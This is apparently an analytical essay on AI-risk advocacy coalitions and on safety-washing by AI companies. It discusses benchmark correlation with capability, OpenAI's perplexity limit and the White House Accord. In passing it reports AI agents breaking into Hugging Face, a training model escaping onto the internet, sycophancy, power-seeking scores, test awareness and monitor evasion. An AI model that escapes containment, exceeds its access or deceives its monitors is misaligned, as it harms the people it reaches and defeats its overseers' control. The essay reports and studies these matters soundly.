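| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Britain, as the proposer | As humans losing control, especially to AI that improves itself | An international agreement that humans must keep control | Most of the details |

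The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes one demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The short paragraph of context before it lists such a wide range of worries that almost anyone would share at least one.

The signatories had different worries, some of which Hardin (2026) collects in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is angry about AI that grooms children and makes money from ads. Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban", while Max Tegmark, the institute's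 president, says experts "want to ban it".

This is a very clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Bengio and Moore can both sign the same sentence for now, but if scientists agreed on a safe design and the public was happy with it, Bengio would presumably want to go ahead and Moore would not.

The demand to prohibit superintelligence is narrow but imprecise. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release uses "most" instead. A prohibition based on the press release's definition could take effect years earlier.

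### What a longer platform added

In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a much longer text. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The organisers deliberately invited no one from the AI industry. The institute released the resulting text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in March.

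Many of the famous names are the same as in October, including Bengio, Russell, Moore, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. So one sentence had already brought the left and right together without a broad platform.

The declaration attracted organisations such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. It offers their members principles on children, jobs and legal liability. But most signatories of the earlier statement were individuals, so some of these organisations might have supported it too if asked.

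The longer list still includes specific demands. The October demand is one of its 33 principles, almost word for word, and some of the others are more specific. One would require companies to test before release whether their chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and another would create criminal penalties for some executives. Others are closer to hopes, such as the principle that AI shouldn't supplant family, friendship and faith communities.

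The longer list lost any indication of which principles the signatories would fight for. The version prepared for the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), commits them only to "the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration.

Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular principle. The organisers chose the guests, and Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that people had worked on the text at several earlier workshops, so the high approval is less surprising. The institute's guest list for New Orleans includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), but none of these three organisations endorsed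 the declaration. They could have had many reasons, including rules against signing other groups' statements.

The institute also polled voters on the principles. Nguyen reports 80% support for keeping humans in charge and protecting children, families and communities, and 69% for preventing AI monopolies, the least popular principle. So a message about control may do slightly better with the public than one about concentrated power. But it's easy to agree with an attractive principle when the pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks.

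### Extinction warnings in a consumer lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Three of them, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the declaration. The fourth was the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

The internet safety groups and consumer advocates suing the AI industry are demanding something much more specific than anything in the October statement. They want an immediate order that stops each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The order would also prohibit work on AI that continuously improves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

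The plaintiffs still have quite different reasons for suing. In their joint press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the head of Heat Initiative talks about chatbots that pushed children toward suicide. The founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund mentions jobs, schools and electricity bills. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI worries that companies are handing AI research to AI.

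The judge doesn't have to choose between these reasons. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems.

Consumer advocates can use extinction warnings whether or not they believe them. In one lawsuit, the plaintiffs quote AI companies' own leaders. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* gives two examples: Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs argue that a company shouldn't sell a product its own leaders consider this dangerous, so their lawyer doesn't have to show that either man is right.

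Here, talk of extinction is evidence against AI companies, though critics have often complained that it makes AI sound impressive and helps the companies. Futerman had suggested something similar in 2023, when suing companies over risks they themselves describe was fairly speculative.

The suit mixes the two framings. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions", which describes misalignment without using the term. They also object that AI helps people make bioweapons, and an obedient system could give that help.

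A specific demand draws objections to its details. If OpenAI trained a model that was better at biology than its current best but worse at programming, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". Enforcement is another problem. In UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, the founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund accepts that a pause has to specify which work must stop, how to verify that it has stopped and what happens to violators. The founder thinks this requires government inspections, which a court can't easily set up. The fund also wants an agreement with China.

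Only four groups filed the suit, compared with well over a hundred that endorsed the declaration. The other groups may have agreed with the suit without joining it, since a lawsuit is expensive and needs only one plaintiff, while signing a declaration is free. The difference in numbers therefore doesn't show that allies leave as demands get more specific.

State governments have similarly combined the two kinds of worry in one lawsuit. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

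### Whose control a compact would protect

The British proposal is much less specific than the lawsuit. On 30 November 2026, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

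Almost any government, including a dictatorship, could accept a compact whose main principle is human control of AI. A ruler who wants perfectly obedient police robots also favours human control. This isn't a serious objection under the narrow framing, because the compact would still help prevent a takeover by misaligned systems. It is a serious objection under the broad framing, because most people in that country would have lost control to whoever commands the robots. The negotiators could address this by specifying whose control they mean, but some of the governments they need would then probably refuse to sign.

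Of the four cases, the British one is the clearest in which more allies could mean a weaker demand, because those allies would have to obey the rule themselves and so have a much stronger interest in keeping it vague. The October statement and the lawsuit suggest that people with many different reasons can still ask for one fairly definite thing.

### What a single demand can do

The opposing view is that campaigners should keep the demand small and let people disagree about everything else. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is an example. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

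The law's sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power. Anthropic endorsed it. They could all support the law without agreeing on how likely extinction was. The law also started plans for a public computing cluster, which would give researchers and smaller companies an alternative to renting computers from large technology companies. So even this fairly narrow law addressed a concern of people who cared more about concentrated power.

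It's hard to know how much SB 53's focus helped it pass. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 may have passed simply because it required less.

Its precise wording also excludes some cases. No physical injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident wouldn't count under the clause on loss of control, though it might under another clause about models that deceive their developers. It also doesn't cover the slow cases that worry supporters of the broad framing.

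A modest law can still help people who want a stronger one. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit argue that the companies violated California's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. SB 53 is probably one of the main sources of that policy.

A campaign to block a law can unite more people than a campaign to pass one. Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes a letter against a federal bill that would stop states from regulating AI. The signatories include a service workers' union, the Center for Biological Diversity and the consumer advocates at Public Citizen. They would probably write very different state laws, but to sign the letter they only had to agree that states should be allowed to regulate AI.

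The People-First Chatbot Act attracted a similar mixture of supporters, including the Alliance for Secure AI and the American Federation of Teachers (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America developed the model for this bill with EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC didn't endorse the 33 principles, so a group that won't sign a long platform may still work on a single bill that AI safety groups support. One example doesn't prove much, but this is what Stix and Maas would have predicted.

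### What allies cost each other

Demand Progress, which organised the letter against the federal bill, believes that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason. That was true for the letter but is less clear for some parts of the declaration.

The declaration opposes AI monopolies but also calls for independent review of some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. Large companies can afford these reviews more easily than new competitors can. Legislators who wanted to put both positions into law would have to decide whether better oversight is worth having fewer companies, a question the declaration can leave open.

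Some principles may also drive away people who support the rest. The declaration opposes legal personhood for AI systems and says companies shouldn't design systems that deserve it. Someone who thinks AI systems may already deserve moral consideration could want strict limits on superintelligence and still refuse to sign. The preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. This is awkward for the AI safety community, because Bostrom, one of its founding thinkers, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to enhance humans.

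Allies also expect support for their own priorities. In spring 2026, 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names afterwards. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, one of the groups that led the letter, had endorsed the pro-human declaration, which includes a demand about superintelligence, in March. There is no evidence of a deal, and the Future of Life Institute may have signed because it agreed with the letter. But coalition members usually do support each other's priorities, which takes time they could have spent on their own main concerns.

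Loss of credibility is harder to measure. A senator who finds a group's call to imprison technology executives absurd may pay less attention to its warning about AI systems that copy themselves. Campaigners who talk only about rogue systems avoid this problem, but they lose anyone who finds rogue systems far-fetched. These campaigns don't show which loss is larger, because nobody has compared how the same lawmakers react to a demand made alone and to the same demand in a long list.

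A federal bill could test the alliance more severely if it set strict rules for the most advanced models, with inspections and a limit on self-improving AI, in return for cancelling state laws on chatbots, hiring software and children's safety. People who hold the narrow framing would have a strong reason to accept, while unions and parents' groups would lose most of what they had won. The groups behind the November lawsuit say they want both federal minimum standards and freedom for states to pass stricter laws, but they haven't had to choose between the two.

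## How each framing is exposed to safety-washing

Campaigns and laws give AI companies a reason to look safe, which can be much cheaper than being safe. A company can safety-wash without lying, and the people doing it may believe they are helping.

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", an older complaint about polluters that advertise their concern for the environment. Adam Scholl used it on LessWrong in 2022, with the example of a butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to run but heavily to advertise. "Ethics-washing" is a few years older. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Metzinger, a member of the group, objected that it had dropped its "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

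Complaints about ethics-washing are mostly about advisory boards with no powers, or principles that companies publish to put off regulation. Safety-washing includes both, and it also has a more technical version. Some safety scores, unlike lists of ethical principles, improve whenever a company trains a bigger model, so the company can present the bigger model as a safer one.

### Three forms

- *Capability gains reported as safety.* A company trains a larger model, which knows more and so repeats fewer popular myths. The company announces that its models have become more truthful. They have, but nobody did any safety research.
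- *Routine work relabelled as safety.* A company that has always fixed bugs in its login page starts listing the fixes in a safety report.
- *Commitments that nobody can be seen to break.* A company promises to pause if the risk becomes unacceptable, and decides for itself what is acceptable.

The company in these examples may well be doing some good, since fewer myths and fewer bugs are welcome, and the promise could be sincere. But lawmakers, customers and funders wrongly think they are getting something beyond what would have happened anyway.

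### How to detect a capability gain

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out a four-step test for capability gains reported as safety. It defines safety-washing more narrowly than most people do, as calling a technique safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else.

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests. They used 12 tests, on subjects such as medicine, school mathematics and common sense, and put the results in a table *B* with one row per model.
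2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by those weights: score = *B* · PC₁.
4. Give the same models a safety test, flip the scale if necessary so that higher means safer, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 100% if the models come in the same order on both, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed.

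For 26 chat models, the single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation across 12 tests. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. The table lists some of the correlations.

| Safety test | What it looks for | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
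| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions (also used in research on supervising AI) | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
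| BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user favours | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS correlates with capability about as strongly as the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues count any correlation under 40% as low.

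The paper also calls the last two results low, which understates them. A correlation of −66.8% is fairly strong and in the wrong direction, since the more capable models more often told users what they wanted to hear. A developer that released a more capable and less sycophantic model would be going against this trend, which would be good evidence of real safety work.

The results don't divide neatly between the two framings. "Alignment", the central word of the narrow framing, did badly, because developers often measure it by asking which answers people prefer, and people prefer clever assistants. But a company couldn't have improved its results on the test closest to the concern behind the narrow framing, power-seeking, just by training a bigger model. The bias tests mostly did well too. One exception, at 76.8%, was the version of BBQ in which the facts are clear. The BBQ paper presents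 this version only as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a measure of safety.

Part of Ren and colleagues' case seems too harsh. They classify GPQA as a capability test, which it is if the result is the model's own score. But its makers designed it for experiments on whether people can get true answers from a system that knows more than they do. Those experiments are about how well people do with the system's help, which the correlation in the table doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues could fairly reply that much of the work using such tests has drifted towards getting models to answer more questions correctly.

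### Why correlation isn't enough

Suppose four models have the capability scores below, and a developer can choose between three safety benchmarks. The numbers are invented.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | |
| Benchmark A | 30 | 42 | 61 | 77 | 1 |
| Benchmark B | 52 | 47 | 55 | 44 | −0.4 |
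| Benchmark C | 90.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 1 |

The models rank in the same order on A as on capability, so A's correlation with capability is 1. The models ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the bottom on capability rank 3, 2, 4 and 1 on B. The differences are 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 14. The formula for *n* models is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), so B's correlation is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

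C also has a correlation of 1, so it is as suspect as A by that test, but its score barely rises with capability. More than doubling the capability score, from 40 to 85, adds only 1.4 points. Suppose the developer retrains Model 3 to be safer, without making it more capable, and its score rises by three points. On A, a slightly more capable model would typically gain that much, since each extra point of capability adds about 1.07 points. On C, each extra point adds only about 0.03, so capability alone would have to rise by nearly 100 points to produce the same gain. The gain on C therefore almost certainly came from the retraining.

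A reader also needs to know the slope, meaning how many points the score rises for a given gain in capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, warning about benchmarks that combine a high correlation with a high slope and noting that ETHICS has both. But a correlation is easier to quote than a slope, and someone who sorted benchmarks by correlation alone would discard benchmark C.

C could still be a poor choice for the developer for other reasons. Its scores are already over 90, so there's little room left to improve. If a model's score varies by two points from one run to the next, a three-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. And with only four models, an unrelated benchmark would put them in exactly the right order by luck one time in 24.

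Ren and colleagues' correlations depend on which models they included. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a phone to some of the best open models of 2024. A test can easily separate models this different and still be little help in judging which of two leading models is safer.

### Newer models

Some figures from 2026 allow a partial check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares several generations of models for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fall as the underlying models get bigger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. In Ren and colleagues' terms, safety and size have a rank correlation of 1 across these four models.

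Kaplan connects the scores with model size and cautions that the models' awareness of being tested makes them harder to interpret, but someone could easily present the score of 2.67 as a triumph of alignment research. The four models also come from one company, which may have improved its methods from one model to the next.

Tests that developers didn't choose are useful for detecting safety-washing. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on Gray Swan's test of cheating, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. On Gray Swan's test of whether malicious instructions hidden in a document can hijack a model, two Google models had the lowest hijacking rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%. If both tests mostly measured general capability, the same models should lead on both. The difference is only weak evidence that they don't, since two imperfect measures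 of the same thing often produce different leaders.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to Nvidia, whose models it scores. The two companies are developing 12 new tests together, though Gray Swan says it pays for its published tests itself and keeps control of the findings. One Nvidia model did very badly on the hijacking test, at 94.3%, so there is no sign of favouritism so far.

OpenAI agrees that it can't claim progress on alignment without measuring it, and in *How we measure alignment* it says that no single method is enough. It combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also admits that newer models may recognise a test environment that fooled earlier ones. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that it uses flattering measures, although OpenAI still chooses all three methods itself.

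### Measures under the narrow framing, labels under the broad one

A company that states the risk narrowly has to show that its systems don't pursue the wrong goals. This usually requires a test score, and the company chooses the test. If it runs 20 tests on a new model that is no safer than the last one, and each score is as likely to rise as to fall, about ten scores will rise, and the company can publish only those.

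The choice of formula may be enough to make a gain in capability look like a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues compared two standard measures of calibration, which is whether a model that is 70% sure of its answers gets about 70% of them right. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that compared its new model with its old one on the Brier score could therefore report better calibration when the new model had mostly just learned more answers.

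Under the broad framing, a company may not need a number to support a claim that its work improves safety. It could list staff training, antivirus software and scholarships as safety work because they all make people, institutions or computers a bit more resilient, and it would be hard to say that any of them didn't belong.

These are tendencies with obvious exceptions. "Alignment" can also be just a label, for instance when it describes work on getting a chatbot to follow formatting instructions. Three cases from 2026 are a harder test of the argument.

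### OpenAI's perplexity limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pointed to a measure that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed. Before learning to act as an assistant, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

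Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 when those results began, which seems small for such a large difference in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they'll be.

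Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One candidate milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI openly presents this measure as a measure of capability, so the correlation with capability that worries Ren and colleagues would be desirable here. The danger is that models could become much more capable without the measure reflecting it. A company could keep its models' loss just above the agreed level, make them far more capable by other means, and truthfully advertise that it had respected the safety limit.

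After learning to predict text, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
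|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher capability is only about 0.2. But Kaplan picked models from a period when reinforcement learning was improving quickly, so these four exaggerate the problem. From GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026, lower loss has clearly been associated with greater capability.

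Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would probably lead companies to train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Companies could also look for better training methods while they wait, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In that case, a limit adopted for safety could make models less safe.

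Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that perplexity ignores gains made after pretraining, that it doesn't match any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. It also acknowledges that companies can't easily compare results because they use different data. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The proposal still contains few firm commitments. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that it sets no number, deadline or arbiter and gives governments no role. The column also casts doubt on the motive, since a company loses customers if it slows down alone but not if its competitors slow down too. OpenAI responds that a common standard would stop careful developers from falling behind. It says that its pause in September, after a model in training got onto the internet through a fault in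 the network filters, made it less competitive.

So far, it would be unfair to call this safety-washing. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors, which an empty gesture wouldn't usually do. Researchers who often criticise the company thanked it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic then published its own curve. But if everyone agreed on a limit that covered only pretraining, the numbers would become much more useful to a company that wanted to look safe.

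Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check them. Several measures are harder to game than one, but a developer would still choose them, and the index in the table above is Anthropic's own version.

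A law, like a pledge, can fail because it relies on the wrong proxy. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed them unless somebody lowered the threshold.

### The White House Accord

Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies meet a promise they made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed the two-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord therefore sounds as if it covers machines far beyond human ability, though much of it would apply to any advanced chatbot.

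Under the accord, the companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to whom the others report. The controls should monitor capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from getting into other people's systems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

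It had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on the dates Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The table adds the least a company could do to comply with each.

| Commitment | Date | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Rename an existing team |
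| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Sign a contract, since nothing fixes when the auditor must finish |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Publish a slow timeline |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Write down what the company already does |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Try to arrange a meeting |

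The last commitment is almost impossible to break. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee didn't meet could say that it had aimed to.

A more serious weakness is that the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a company's controls are adequate. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for an independent assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its monitor to read one in every 100 actions that its agents take. If the auditor finds that it does, the company gets a clean report, even if one in 100 is too few. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't name a common auditor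 or a single testing method, so six clean reports could each mean something different.

This kind of audit would still catch some real problems. OpenAI intended its network filters to keep a model in training off the internet, but in September they failed to do so. An outside engineer checking the filters might have found the fault first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord on roughly these grounds, saying that several layers of audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and according to the accord, its measures might one day become law.

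The accord mostly uses the narrow framing. It covers models that behave in ways their makers didn't intend, along with a few kinds of misuse, so a well-behaved system that left most people without influence would pass every layer. Its weak points are labels and promises, which, as argued above, are associated more with the broad framing. It contains no flattering measures. A narrow statement of the risk seems to protect against vague labels only if somebody turns it into a test.

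### Resilience as a company's contribution

Resilience is a better example of what can go wrong with a broad label. Simons and colleagues, who tried to score Microsoft's contributions to resilience, warn that the word could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use it to promote their charitable projects and to argue against regulation. The word can also shift responsibility, because if society has to become resilient to AI agents, everyone else has to adjust while the people who deploy the agents don't seem to need to change what they do.

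The societal resilience framework shows how broadly the label can apply, even when people use it carefully. A company can add to society's capacity to cope by offering customer support that helps after an incident. It can add to longer-term capacity with a product that finds software flaws, or with tools that give people better access to institutions. These could all be valuable, but a company would probably sell them even if it had never heard of societal resilience.

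Two features of the framework make it harder to abuse. First, it counts against a company as well as for it, since the more widely the company's agents spread, the more depends on them when they fail. Suppose a company puts agents into half the hospitals in a country and sells those hospitals a tool for switching the agents off. The company would mention the tool in a press release, but Simons and colleagues' indicators would also record the hospitals' new dependence on the agents. Second, the framework ties resilience to a particular threat, here AI agents, so a company can't claim credit for being helpful in general.

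A company that writes longer documents may look more resilient than one that does more. It would help to compare a company's current work with what it did before anyone talked about resilience. If Microsoft was already selling the same security products then, they would be routine work with a new label. A new shutdown feature that customers never asked for would look much more like a contribution.

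The broad framing is therefore exposed to safety-washing through its label, roughly as expected. A resilience score would give it the narrow framing's problem too, because companies would then have a number to improve.

### Questions that expose safety-washing

Two promises Anthropic made in November 2026 are useful test cases. It put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. And for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says more generally that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't.

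These questions work whichever way a company states the risk.

1. Who outside the company could see it break the promise? Hardly anyone could in this case. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that only Anthropic's own documents give the original date and the new one. A delay of over a month also appears in the papers for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and even this hostile writer therefore believes that something moved.

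2. What would the company have done anyway? Anthropic's products kept coming out, including two new models in November, ten days before it listed its shares. What it gave up, if anything, was time on a model that nobody outside had seen. It did warn investors that safety measures could cost it revenue.

3. What doesn't the label cover? The 14-day rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which research that is. Someone who wants to use the new model to make its successor better at following instructions could call the project alignment. MT-Bench's correlation of 78.7% suggests that such a project might well make the successor more capable too.

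4. Would the result look the same if the company had only made its models more capable? Anthropic could answer this for the research it exempts by publishing capability scores before and after, along with the slope of any safety test it uses.

5. What happens if the answer is bad? Anthropic decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to start training. A promise to wait until an outside evaluator agreed would be easier to believe.

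6. Who can publish what an outsider finds? METR, a research group that evaluates AI, recently had unusually deep access to Anthropic and studied how much AI is speeding up its research. It put the speed-up at roughly a factor of two. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings which most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Readers got the verdict without part of the evidence for it, and an auditor under the White House Accord could end up in the same position.
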